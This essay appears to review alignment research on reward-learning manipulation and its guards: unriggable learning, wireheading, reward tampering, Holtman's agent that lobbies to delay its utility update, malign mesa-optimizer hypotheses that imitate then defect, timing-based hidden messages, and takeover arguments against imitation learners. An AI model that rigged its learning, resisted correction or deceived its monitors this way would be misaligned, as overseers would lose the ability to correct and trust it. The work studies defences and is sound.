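Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the proof takes one line. Before the agent gathers any evidence, the average of its possible future beliefs about the environment equals its current belief, whatever evidence it plans to gather. If the reward function depends only on the environment, the expected conclusion inherits this property:

$$\sum_{h_n} P(h_n \mid h_m, \pi, \xi) \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_n, \xi) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \eta, \mu)\, P(\mu \mid h_m, \xi)$$

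The policy $\pi$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so the agent can't affect the result by changing it.

The coin shows that the plain converse is false. But Armstrong and colleagues prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart if the set of environments is large enough. The set of all deterministic environments always suffices. The counterpart makes the same predictions about observations and has the same average reward function after every history, so it leads to the same optimal behaviour.

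The counterpart is the average reward function before any evidence plus, for each question the agent might ask, the shift that the environment's answer would cause. In the coin example the starting point is $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$, and an answer of "banker" or a toss of heads each adds $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$. If the mother would say "banker" and the coin would land heads, the reward function is $\tfrac{3}{2}R_B - \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$. If she would say "banker" and it would land tails, the shifts cancel, leaving $\tfrac{1}{2}R_B + \tfrac{1}{2}R_D$. A child that asks its mother and hears "banker" doesn't know how the coin would land, so it averages the two and gets exactly $R_B$, as before. This works in general because the process is unriggable, which means that the possible shifts from any question the agent did *not* ask average out to zero.

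The result is less reassuring than it may sound. Since the counterpart leads to the same behaviour, a child that followed it would toss the coin too. It would also believe that success in medicine counts as bad when the mother and the coin agree on banking, though nobody in the story thinks so. The fact that settles what the agent should want therefore has to be the right one, and the mathematics doesn't help designers choose it.

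### What the envelope would have said

Armstrong and colleagues also show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose we tell an agent to maximise the reward function that someone will put in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can rig this by writing the note itself. If we instead tell it to maximise the function that *would have been* in the envelope had the agent never been switched on, it can still forge the note, but it would learn nothing from the forgery about what the envelope would otherwise have contained. More generally, designers choose a default policy, and the agent maximises the reward function that the original process would have learned if the agent had followed that policy.

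The two approaches were compared in a small grid world with the same careers. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The father stands closer than the mother. The default policy is to walk straight to the mother, so her answer is correct by definition.

| What the parents would say | What the ordinary agent does | Its own estimate of its reward | Its reward by the mother's answer | Reward of the counterfactual agent |
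|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each answer equally likely, independently | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent knows what answer it would get. It therefore avoids asking, because while it stays uncertain it can keep counting the money as worth half of 10. A village system with the same flaw might put off a survey whose result it could already predict.

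The counterfactual agent does at least as well in every row, but the approach has drawbacks. Armstrong and colleagues say that a learning process which people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. This conflicts with the hope that people will keep correcting a nearly good process until it becomes a good one. To avoid rigging entirely, designers have to work out a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". These definitions may be as hard to write as the values the agent was supposed to learn.

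### Pointing at values without exposing them

A system that learns what people want needs some source of information about their values, and it could take control of most of the obvious sources. Suppose a villager presses a button whenever she is pleased. A capable system that maximises button presses will take control of the button. We could replace the button with a box that works out what the villagers would want to reward, but the system would then have a reason to take control of the box.

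The system has less reason to tamper with the box if it judges plans in advance, by predicting each plan's outcome and feeding the prediction into the box as it is now. A plan to rewire the box will normally score badly, because the present box assigns no value to being rewired. A reference like this is called a *stable pointer to value* if it keeps picking out what people want without giving the agent a reason to tamper with what it refers to. The box is not a stable pointer if it refers to whatever the villagers will want later, because the system could then make their wishes very easy to satisfy by giving them a drug that made them want only the drug.

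In *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt and Hutter (2016) look for a stable pointer in an ordinary reward signal. (Wireheading means tampering with one's own reward signal.) Their agent treats the reward as evidence about an unknown utility function and tries to maximise that function. This alone doesn't prevent wireheading. Suppose a chess agent thinks it two-thirds likely that a loss is worth −1 and one-third likely that a loss is worth +1, while a neutral position is worth 0 either way. It can lose on purpose and set its sensor to report +1. If the agent takes that report at face value, it will conclude that losing is worth +1, so it expects a utility of 1 from this plan.

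Value reinforcement learning therefore adds a constraint. The agent may take an action only if, in every state $s$ the action might lead to,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s)$$

Here $B$ is the probability that the sensor will report $r$, and $C$ is the probability that $r$ is the true utility of the state, given the agent's current beliefs about the utility function. With the rigged sensor, the probability of +1 is 1 under $B$ but only one-third under $C$, so the constraint forbids the plan. Everitt and Hutter prove that permitted actions leave the agent's expected beliefs about the utility function unchanged. The agent then values each action by its current beliefs, so a loss is worth $\tfrac{2}{3}(-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}(1) = -\tfrac{1}{3}$, and the agent prefers the neutral position.

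One advantage of this constraint is that nobody has to list the ways the agent could tamper with its sensor. In a toy test with 20 states, a standard reinforcement learner always chose a state that faked the maximum reward, while under most settings the constrained agent could choose only states that did not fake the reward. However, the proof covers a single action followed by a single reward. It also requires the designers to supply $B$ and $C$ that agree whenever the sensor works, and how to do this robustly was still an open question.

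### Removing the motive to tamper

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) take a more general approach. An agent can have an incentive to change something as a means to reward only if there is a causal path from its actions, through that thing, to its reward. They draw these paths as diagrams and look for designs without the dangerous ones. They cover tampering with both the reward function and the information it receives.

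One of their examples is a grid world in which people want diamonds but the reward function initially rewards rocks. The agent can visit a user who corrects the function, or step on tiles that change it directly. A standard agent makes both rocks and diamonds rewarding and collects everything. Alternative designs behave quite differently:

- An agent that preserves its goals, as an expected utility maximiser normally does, avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks.
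- An agent that judges the future by its current function but *ignores* how a change would affect its later behaviour has no reason to seek or avoid one. It accepts the correction and gathers diamonds.
- An agent that tries to learn the intended function directly visits the user as soon as it can, provided that it knows the user is trustworthy.
- An agent that follows the counterfactual approach predicts what the user would have done under the default policy, and gathers diamonds.

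Everitt and colleagues suggest preventing input tampering by rewarding the agent for what it believes about the world instead of what its sensors show. If the agent tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera, it still believes there is no diamond. This works only if the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

These claims depend on assumptions that could easily fail in a process with several participants. One is that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can inspect the reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate. A newcomer who bargains with the village's system could exploit this. An agent that wants to learn what people want may also try too hard to find out. Everitt and colleagues mention that it might forcefully interrogate the user.

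### Compensating the agent for an update

Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, insists that people be able to change the agent's reward function while it runs. He gives them an input terminal for uploading a new reward function and tries to make the agent indifferent to whether they use the terminal.

In his toy world an agent runs a car factory for 25 time steps. It starts with the reward function $R_P$, but the people come to prefer electric cars and upload $R_E$:

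$$R_P = 2 \times \text{petrol cars} + 1 \times \text{electric cars}$$

$$R_E = -2 \times \text{petrol cars} + 1 \times \text{electric cars}$$

At each step the agent can build 10 petrol cars or 10 electric cars. It can also build 9 petrol cars and spend the remaining resources on lobbying, which delays the update by $L$ steps. Without lobbying, the update comes just after the sixth step.

An ordinary agent has good reason to lobby. If $L = 0.5$, it gives up two petrol cars, worth 4 units of reward, for two rounds of lobbying. This gains it one extra step under $R_P$, in which it can earn 20 units instead of the 10 it would earn from electric cars under $R_E$. In the simulations, this agent lobbied at every positive value of $L$ that Holtman tried, and when $L$ was 2 or 5, the people never made the update.

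Holtman's solution is a balancing term. Let $p$ be the old reward function and $i$ the new one. At the moment of the change, the agent receives an extra reward of

$$V_p - V_i$$

where $V_p$ is what an agent could expect to earn from then on if it pursued $p$ forever, and $V_i$ is the same for $i$. (The full definition discounts later rewards, which we can ignore here.) After the sixth step 19 steps remain, so $V_p = 19 \times 20 = 380$ and $V_i = 19 \times 10 = 190$. The update costs the agent 190 units and the balancing term gives it 190 back. Lobbying now gains it nothing and still costs petrol cars, and in this toy world the agent with the balancing term never lobbied at any level of $L$.

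However, the agent always takes the action that would be best if its current reward function would never change, which Holtman calls "bureaucratic blindness". In one simulation, it interrupted production to build extra petrol car machinery right before the update, then never used that machinery.

The lobbying also returned in a second toy world, where the people eventually disable the machinery that makes petrol cars if the factory keeps building them after the update. The balancing term depends on an imagined future in which the agent ignores the update. That future is less profitable in this world, so the compensation no longer covers the loss. When $L$ was between 0.4 and 0.8, the agent lobbied to delay the update. At 1 and above it stopped again, apparently because the imagined agent could lobby well enough to keep its machinery for longer, which raised the compensation. Holtman finds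 it encouraging that the guard became more robust as the agent became more powerful. But the reason seems specific to this example, so it would be risky to expect the same pattern elsewhere.

### Is there a fixed fact to learn?

The definition of an uninfluenceable process requires facts about the environment that determine what people want. Commenters on *Uninfluenceable learning agents* disagree about whether such facts exist. One distinguishes narrow values, such as having a nice time and staying in control of one's AI systems, from ambitious values about how the universe should be in the long run. Many narrow values may exist when the learning starts, but on this view people can make their ambitious values coherent only by reflecting, so a learner can't look them up beforehand. Another commenter replies that a person's values are already implicit in the algorithm her brain is running,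 and asks why she should care now how a long reflection turns out if her values appear only at the end of it.

If the first commenter is right, anything that influences the villagers' reflection also influences what the system is supposed to learn. Designers could avoid this by having the system aim at what the households wanted on a fixed date, such as 1 January. Nobody can change those past wishes, so the process would be uninfluenceable. But if the households opposed the harbour in January and came to want it after seeing honest figures in March, the system would still never build it. A process that aims at whatever they want *now* would build it, but would also have an incentive to change what they want.

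The counterfactual approach is a reasonable compromise because it keeps the changes of mind that would have happened under the default policy. But as Everitt and colleagues note, such an agent may ignore a real update that people would not have made in the hypothetical world. If the villagers decided on the harbour only because the system explained the figures to them, their decision wouldn't count, even if the explanation was excellent. The problem gets worse with time, and after twenty years the system might be serving hypothetical villagers who have little in common with the real ones.

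Even when the system is learning about a fixed fact, preventing it from manipulating its learning doesn't prevent it from manipulating people in pursuit of what it has learned. Suppose it has permanently concluded that the villagers want to smile more. Nothing it does can change this conclusion, so the learning process is uninfluenceable, but the system could still put a drug in the well to make them smile.

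### A guard on one agent does not bind another

Both definitions concern the policies of a single agent, the learner. Everyone else's actions are part of the environment $\mu$. Suppose the village's system accepts whatever wishes it finds in a survey box at noon, and can't touch the box. The process is uninfluenceable, because a fact about the environment determines its conclusion. If the newcomer fills the box, the process is still uninfluenceable, but its output depends entirely on what she wants, so she has captured it.

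Everitt and Hutter say explicitly that their theorem does not rule out someone else tampering with the agent's reward. Holtman's agent is even more exposed, because he proves that, under certain conditions, it is "indifferent to who or what controls" the future signals from its terminal. This indifference reduces its incentive to manipulate the villagers, but also gives it no reason to defend the terminal for their sake. If the newcomer got hold of the terminal, the agent would accept her reward function as readily as theirs.

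A better design would define the correct reward function by what the households actually want and treat the box only as evidence. The newcomer would then have to fool the system's inference, and whether that worked would depend on how much tampering the system expected. Suppose the system starts with a 10 percent probability that the households want a casino, honest surveys are right 95 percent of the time, and the survey it receives favours the casino. If the system assumes that surveys are always honest, its probability rises to about 68 percent. If it assigns a 50 percent probability to the newcomer having forged the result, it rises to only about 17 percent.

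This suspicion makes it harder for her to get her casino, but it also means that if the households really do want one, the system will mostly disregard them when they say so. A newcomer who can't control the survey may be satisfied with making it useless. The system also needs assumptions about tampering. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that learns people's preferences directly can't work out from its data how those data relate to what people want, because it never observes the preferences themselves. The designers have to specify that relationship, so they would need to anticipate what the newcomer might do.

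The counterfactual approach helps against some newcomers. If the system created the newcomer, she doesn't exist in the world where it followed a harmless default policy, so her influence is removed. If she came to the village on her own, she exists and forges the survey in both worlds. Even when the system created her, it has to estimate the hypothetical world from evidence it collects in the real one, where she can interfere. The estimate is no safer if the newcomer is a malign hypothesis, because the hypothesis is then part of the reasoning that produces the estimate.

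## When a hypothesis inside the learner has its own goals

To predict what the households want, the village's system compares many hypotheses, one of which might contain an agent. The agent could predict the households perfectly for years to gain influence over the system's conclusions, then make one false prediction that serves its own ends. A hypothesis that works this way is malign. The agent doesn't need to forge a survey or win a vote. Researchers often discuss such hypotheses under the name "mesa-optimizer", which Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a learned model that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal.

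### Why good predictions don't rule it out

Demski sets out the basic argument in a 2021 post, *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*. A rich space of hypotheses contains some malign ones, even if they are a tiny fraction of it. A powerful search discards almost all hypotheses except those that score best on the data. Some malign hypotheses score very well, so the search may return one of them.

More data won't fix this. Let $H$ be an honest hypothesis, and let $M$ be a malign one that makes exactly the same predictions until the vote on who controls the fund. After the system has seen data $d$, their relative probability is

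$$\frac{P(M \mid d)}{P(H \mid d)} = \frac{P(M)}{P(H)} \times \frac{P(d \mid M)}{P(d \mid H)}$$

Until that vote, the last factor is exactly 1, so ten thousand correct predictions don't change the ratio. A low error rate doesn't help much either, because if $M$ is wrong only once in ten thousand predictions, it still chooses which one to get wrong.

That leaves the prior. It could favour simple hypotheses, but Demski doubts that this would put malign ones at a disadvantage. A malign hypothesis has to contain goals and a method of planning as well as predict, which should make it longer than an honest one. But people make plans, so a hypothesis that predicts people must already describe planning, and a malign hypothesis can reuse that description. Inserting a short piece of code may even be enough to make any honest hypothesis treacherous. The extra length would be a small handicap for a hypothesis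 that evidence can't make less likely. If the insertion took 10 bits, and each extra bit halved a hypothesis's prior probability, the malign version would start with about a thousandth of the honest version's probability.

Penalising slow computation has problems too. Levin complexity, a standard measure, adds one bit to a hypothesis's complexity each time its running time doubles, and designers could use a harsher penalty. But a human brain does a roughly constant amount of work for each thing it says or does, so any penalty that allows long outputs will also allow a hypothesis as clever as a human. If a malign hypothesis needs a long calculation to decide when to act, it can spread the work over the years it has to keep running anyway.

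Demski complains that we have no argument that malign hypotheses won't win, though we might have expected to have one. None of this shows that they are likely to win.

### How worried should we be?

Cohen and Hutter (2025) think the danger is small for imitation learners, systems trained to act as a human would. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took over and then let everyone die would therefore imitate humans very badly, and training is a powerful search for good imitators.

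This seems right for situations like those in the training data. It is less reassuring about a system that finds itself able to take control, because nobody has observed what people do when they suddenly have that much power. And a malign hypothesis imitates well until the moment it doesn't. So a lot depends on whether such a hypothesis would arise in the first place, and Cohen and Hutter reply to six arguments that an imitator would end in disaster. They deal with four of them fairly quickly:

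- Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that good prediction requires choices about what to think about, that a part of the system making these choices would have accuracy as its goal, and that it could best achieve this by taking control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this part has never seen its choices affect anything outside the computation. A model in which they affect only the computation explains everything it has seen, and is simpler.
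- Krueger argued in 2019 that "accomplish X optimally" is a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator might learn to optimise. The reply is that no human prepares for a task by taking over the world, which makes the two easy to tell apart.
- Branwen suggested in 2022 that an imitator of human writing might conclude that it was in a story about a superintelligence, and play the part. But a human author doesn't know how to take over the real world, so an imitation of the author wouldn't write a plan that worked.
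- Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system able to simulate human planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter accept this, but point out that a plan computed inside a simulation does nothing unless something carries it out.

The fifth argument, from Christiano in 2016, is stranger and harder to dismiss. It supposes a simple universe in which intelligent beings evolve. They realise that predictors elsewhere might be simulating universes like theirs to explain some data, so they start broadcasting the kind of data that an important decision might depend on. Some of their broadcasts happen to match what the village's system has seen. The hypothesis that the system's data comes from these beings then fits perfectly, until they broadcast a deliberate error at a moment that suits them. This hypothesis might also be very short, since it has to specify only the laws of the simple universe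 and where to read the output.

Cohen and Hutter reply that we can always leave the beings out of the hypothesis. If the beings sample from the important and exploitable worlds, then "my data is a sample from the important and exploitable worlds" explains the same data and should be simpler. The beings also don't make it any easier to specify where in the world the observations come from, because they have to pick out the village too.

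Christiano had resisted this kind of reply in an earlier exchange with Cohen, under Cohen's 2021 forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. He argued that part of a program isn't always shorter than the whole. For example, "run program X, treat its output as a new program, and run that" can be a much shorter description than the new program itself. The beings might also reason with a better prior than the one the designers wrote down, and so identify the true model of the village faster than the learner does. Christiano wouldn't be surprised if, among models a trillion bits long, the honest one needed 100 bits more than a malign one. That would make the malign one $2^{100}$ (about $10^{30}$) times more probable at the start. Cohen's best guess is that the honest model is the shorter one. Neither offers a calculation, and the answer matters a great deal for Cohen's proposed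 guard.

The remaining argument comes from Hubinger and colleagues. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which training changes slightly after each example. Suppose a network contains an agent that has its own goals and knows it is being trained this way. It has a reason to imitate humans well during training, so that the changes don't affect its goals, and to pursue those goals later. Cohen and Hutter have two main replies. The first is that the agent has no need to believe in a world that continues after the next change, because nothing in its task depends on that. The second is that the agent's only useful contribution during training is to approve the output of whatever part of the network imitates humans. This requires no intelligence, so training should gradually remove the agent.

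They admit that the second reply isn't conclusive, partly because it depends on how the network is built. The first also looks weaker now, because researchers have seen trained language models act to preserve their existing preferences, although those models were not pure imitators. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion doesn't extend to systems that plan over the long term to maximise a reward, which they consider very dangerous. A system that learns what the households want and then plans how to get it falls between pure imitators and these long-term planners.

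### Acting only on agreement

Cohen is sufficiently unsure about all this to want a guard as well. The one that Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose does not require anyone to know which hypotheses are malign. Suppose that the village has an honest treasurer, and the system learns to spend the fund as she would. At each decision it does the following:

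1. It gives every model of the treasurer a weight, starting from a prior and updating by Bayes' rule on the choices she made herself. The system's own choices don't count as evidence.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each model whose weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. A smaller $\alpha$ keeps more models.
3. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it.
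4. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the probability left over, it asks the treasurer to choose.

Say that it has kept three models, and that the treasurer must choose between a well (A) and a road (B).

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Model 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Lowest | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The system picks A with probability 0.1, picks B with probability 0.1, and asks the treasurer with probability 0.8. If the models began with equal weights and she answers A, the weights become 0.50, 0.44 and 0.06. If the same decision comes up and she answers A again, the third model's weight falls to about 0.007. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the system then drops it. The lowest probabilities among the remaining models are 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B, so the system now asks with probability 0.1.

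The guard works as long as one of the models kept is the true model of the treasurer, whatever the others predict. A malign hypothesis can then make the system ask her, but it can't make it take any action by itself with a higher probability than she would have given it. Including the times when the system asks, any action is at most $1 + \theta$ times as likely as it would have been if she had made the decision, where $\theta$ is the probability of asking. In the example, if Model 3 is the true one, then A happens with probability $0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.18$ instead of 0.1.

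### What the theorems guarantee

Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true model, $|\mathcal{A}|$ the number of possible actions, and $\theta_t$ the probability of asking at step $t$. It is convenient to define

$$K = |\mathcal{A}|\,\alpha^{-3}\left(24w^{-1} + 12\right)$$

The true model has to stay among the kept models forever. Call this event $E$. Cohen and colleagues prove that

$$P(E) \geq 1 - \frac{\alpha}{w}$$

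When the treasurer's choices come from the true model, the inverse of that model's weight never rises in expectation. It starts at $1/w$, so the chance that it ever exceeds $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha/w$. The system can drop the true model only after that happens, so in the example, where $w = 1/3$ and $\alpha = 0.01$, the risk of ever losing it is at most 3 percent. Hubinger worried that malign models might cooperate by predicting perfectly until they had crowded out the true one, and then all defect at once. A low enough $\alpha$ limits the chance of this.

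The system also asks less and less often:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \leq K$$

It may go on asking forever, but at a diminishing rate. Let $i_t(a)$ be the probability that the system takes action $a$ by itself, and $d_t(a)$ the probability that the treasurer would take it. If $\alpha < w$, then the system comes to resemble her:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\Big(\sum_{a}\left|i_t(a) - d_t(a)\right|\Big)^3 \,\Big|\, E\right] \leq \frac{K}{1 - \alpha/w}$$

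Two further results assume that the treasurer and the rest of the world respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. Again with $\alpha < w$, the first compares everything that happens in $t$ steps under the system with what would have happened under the treasurer, given $E$ in both cases. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}_t \leq \frac{K^{1/3}}{(1-\alpha/w)^2}\,t^{2/3} - \log\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{w}\right)$$

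The other result matters most for capture. If a bad event would have had probability $p$ over $t$ steps with the treasurer in charge, then the probability that it happens under the system while $E$ holds is at most

$$\frac{t^2K}{\left(\log\dfrac{t^2K}{27p} - 3\log\log\left(1 + \dfrac{t^{2/3}K^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\right)\right)^3}$$

This bound approaches zero as $p$ does. If the treasurer would almost never hand the fund to the newcomer, a system that imitates her is unlikely to do so either.

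However, the bounds are very loose. Even with only three models and two actions, $K$ is 168 million. The limit on asking then allows more than 300 million steps on which the system asks with probability 0.8. For a single step, the bound on bad events falls below 1 only if $p$ is less than about $10^{-240}$, although the simple argument above shows that one step can at most double the probability of any event. Cohen thinks that much tighter bounds are possible.

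The guard did far better in a toy test. A travel agent recommended restaurants to three fussy clients, who would quit if the recommendations stopped looking like hers. The imitator began with about half a million models of her and used $\alpha = 10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked for help an average of 487 times per run, about 4 percent of the roughly 12,000 times a client wanted a recommendation. No client quit. But none of the half-million models was a clever agent waiting for a chance to take over, so the test is better evidence of how much help the guard requires than of how well it prevents takeover.

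### Is the true model there to be kept?

Everything above assumes that the true model is one of the candidates. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic in many settings. They think it plausible that a good approximation to the true model would be enough, but they haven't proved it. They also concede that they can't give general guidance on estimating $w$, which designers need to know to choose $\alpha$.

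In Demski's example, Sally has opinions about flowers and about butter, and nobody could infer one set from the other. An honest model of her happens to be right about flowers, and a malign model happens to be right about butter. Then butter unexpectedly becomes a huge part of Sally's life. The honest model makes so many mistakes that it drops out of the top hundred, and if the rest are all malign, they can agree on something terrible.

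Cohen answers that for every malign model that is accurate about butter, there should be an honest one that is too, and that an intelligent learner would soon combine its knowledge of butter and flowers into one hypothesis. This is a good reply if the learner considers every reasonable hypothesis. Cohen grants that a learner that generates only a few candidates might miss the honest one. Any practical learner will probably generate only a few.

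### How many questions?

Christiano's main objection is that the system may have to ask too many questions. Suppose there are a thousand models, 999 of them malign, and each malign model misbehaves on a different decision. The system then has to ask 999 questions, because each time one model disagrees with the rest, and the system can't tell whether that model is the honest one. In general, the number of questions can grow in proportion to $1/w$, and Christiano thinks $w$ is probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a model of a human.

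Cohen considers this an unlikely worst case. Most wrong models are wrong about ordinary things, so early answers should eliminate perhaps half of them at a time. Only models that can predict the treasurer properly will survive this phase, and the outcome then depends on how much weight the malign ones have compared with the honest one. He adds that malign models have little reason to spread out their attempts. Doing so would exhaust the treasurer's patience, which helps malign models in general, but each model that makes an attempt loses its place. Christiano replies that if there are a billion competent malign models and we are willing to ask only a billion questions, we should expect to lose at least the value of the billionth-best opportunity for treachery.

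Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a way to ask fewer questions. Assume that the malign models have a total prior weight of at most $\epsilon$, and that the true model has at least $\delta$. Consider only yes-or-no decisions and models that make definite predictions. If the surviving models that say yes outweigh those that say no by more than $\epsilon$, the malign ones can't be responsible for the difference, so the system says yes. It also acts if no surviving model disagrees, and otherwise it asks. The number of questions is then roughly

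$$\log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \frac{\epsilon}{\delta}$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, that is on the order of a hundred questions. Christiano accepted that this settles the matter for such simple cases, and expected something like $\epsilon^2/\delta^2$ for people who behave partly at random. But he gave significant probability to $\epsilon/\delta$ being $2^{100}$ or more, in which case the village would never finish asking. So whether the guard is practical depends on the length of malign hypotheses, which was the subject of the earlier dispute. Kosoy also noted that a series of actions can be dangerous even if each one came from a different harmless model.

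### The price of keeping many models

Demski points out that keeping a hundred models could make a system a hundred times slower. Cohen replies that an ideal Bayesian learner has to compare a vast number of hypotheses anyway, and that the guard only requires it to remember the runners-up. This is true of the ideal learner, but modern training adjusts a single neural network step by step. There are no runners-up to remember, so the designers would have to train many networks separately. Hubinger thinks that networks from the same training process will tend to behave alike, so they may also fail together.

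Cohen considers this an engineering problem that people haven't yet tried very hard to solve, and he would rather have a solution in theory than none. Kosoy suggested a few ways to approximate the guard, such as evolving a population of networks and checking how well they agree. None of these has the guarantees that make the original guard attractive.

### When asking is dangerous

The guard relies on it being safe to ask the treasurer. Demski thinks this is the weakest point, because malign hypotheses can choose when the system asks. For example, a self-driving car might hand control to a passenger in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. More worryingly, the timing of a question also sends a message to the outside world, which he assumes a sufficiently intelligent agent could exploit.

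In response to the car example, Cohen argues that an imitator copies what the human would do *if asked at that moment*. If she would crash, the honest models predict a crash, and the car crashes whether or not it asks her. The danger therefore comes from imitating an unprepared driver, and designers could reduce it by warning her a few seconds ahead. As for messages, a malign model can disagree with the honest models once before its false prediction counts against it. If it can choose among a million moments to do so, its choice conveys about 20 bits, which Cohen doubts would be enough for anyone to end the world.

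He seems right that 20 bits is very different from an unlimited channel, though many malign models working together would have more. For the village, who answers is probably a bigger problem. If the newcomer takes the treasurer's place, the system will learn to imitate the newcomer, much as Holtman's agent would obey whoever held its terminal. The guard protects against hypotheses inside the system by relying completely on a human outside it, so it doesn't make the learning uninfluenceable.

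The guard also needs a human who knows the answer, as a treasurer does when asked how she would spend the fund today. Nobody knows what the households would want after a thousand years of ideal reflection. A process like CEV could use the guard to imitate people who are trying to work this out, but if its models disagreed about what that reflection would conclude, no human could tell it which model was right.

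### Needing fewer models to agree

A single eccentric model can make Cohen's system ask about everything. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, relax the requirement. They start with $k$ models and assume that at least $s$ are safe, without knowing which. Their algorithm picks a model at random and draws a possible output $y$ from it. It accepts $y$ with probability

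$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities that the models give } y}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}$$

If the algorithm rejects $y$, it tries again, and after $R$ failures it abstains. With the three models in the table, $s = 1$ and $R = 1$, it gives A and B a probability of 0.1 each and abstains with probability 0.8. These probabilities match those of Cohen's guard, except that the algorithm abstains instead of asking. With $s = 2$, it chooses A with probability 0.45 and B with probability 0.15, and abstains with probability 0.4. Raising $R$ to 3 as well reduces the probability of abstaining to about 0.06.

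The guarantee is much cleaner than those for the imitator. For any set $U$ of unsafe outputs, however anyone defines it,

$$P(\text{output in } U) \leq R \times \text{average risk of the } s \text{ safest models}$$

where a model's risk is the probability that it produces something in $U$. An attacker who wanted to plant the same hidden trigger would have to plant it in more than $k - s$ of the models. The algorithm also limits hidden messages to $\log_2(R+1)$ bits per response, which is 2 bits when $R = 3$. Kalai and colleagues warn that repeated responses can leak more in total, so a thousand of them might carry 2,000 bits. Their guarantee also doesn't cover harms that arise only over several interactions, and a patient newcomer might work in just this way.

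The main drawback is abstention. Let $Z$ be the sum, over all possible outputs, of the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities. The algorithm abstains with probability $(1-Z)^R$, so it works well only when safe models give similar probabilities to the same outputs. Even harmless language models may overlap very little, because two honest systems could agree completely about the village budget and still almost never write the same report. The method looks more promising for short decisions, such as a choice between a well and a road, than for long plans.

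*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) describes a variant that abstains less. When every attempt fails, it tosses a coin to decide whether to abstain or return one of the rejected candidates. To choose that candidate, it shortlists up to $s$ that came closest to acceptance. For each, it drops the $s$ lowest probabilities assigned by the models and adds up the rest, then picks the candidate with the largest total. This seems to give some influence back to a malign model, which can make its own probability for an output arbitrarily high.

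### Systems that do more than imitate

The village may want a system that spends the fund better than the treasurer would. A common approach is to train an agent to maximise a reward, while penalising it for straying from a model that imitates people. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do*, argue that this is unreliable when the imitator is an ordinary Bayesian predictor. Such a predictor is uncertain in unfamiliar situations, so it gives some probability to actions that no trusted person would take. If it gives one of them a 1 percent chance, an agent that always takes that action incurs a penalty of only $-\log 0.01$, or about 4.6, which a large enough reward will outweigh. They suggest using the asking imitator as the reference instead. It gives an action no probability if even one kept model rules it out, which makes the penalty infinite. So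 far, computing this exactly requires too much computation.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. It would generate theories to explain its observations and answer questions by weighing those theories. It could also estimate the chance that another system's plan would do harm and block the plan if that chance was too high. Averaging over theories gives a malign one less power to obstruct than Cohen's guard does, since a theory with 1 percent of the weight can change any answer by at most one percentage point. But averaging protects less if malign theories have most of the weight, because a single honest theory can no longer hold them back.

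A system without goals may still contain a theory that has them. Demski once told someone who believed that mesa-optimizers would not appear in networks trained only to predict that we have little idea when they appear. If he is right, a Scientist AI would remove one possible source of takeover, the system's own goals, but the people using it would still need a reason to trust the theories behind its answers.

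## Newcomers who vote or bargain

A newcomer who can't corrupt what the village's system learns may still be able to take part in its decisions. The system could then estimate everyone's preferences correctly, including hers, and still give her the fund because of how it combines those preferences.

Suppose a council of nine members decides how many of every 1,000 coins in the fund should go towards a harbour. All nine say 5. The newcomer joins the council and says 1,000. She could gain influence through an extreme answer, copies of herself, a majority that always votes together, or threats about what will happen if the council doesn't reach an agreement. There are guards against all of these, but each has a drawback, and some give her a different kind of power.

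### Extreme reports

If the council takes the mean of the ten reports, the harbour gets

$$\frac{9 \times 5 + 1000}{10} = 104.5$$

The nine members can't undo this by lying, since the mean would still be 100 even if they all reported 0. The newcomer can also exaggerate to get a smaller amount. If she wants the harbour to get 50 coins, she reports 455, and the mean is exactly 50.

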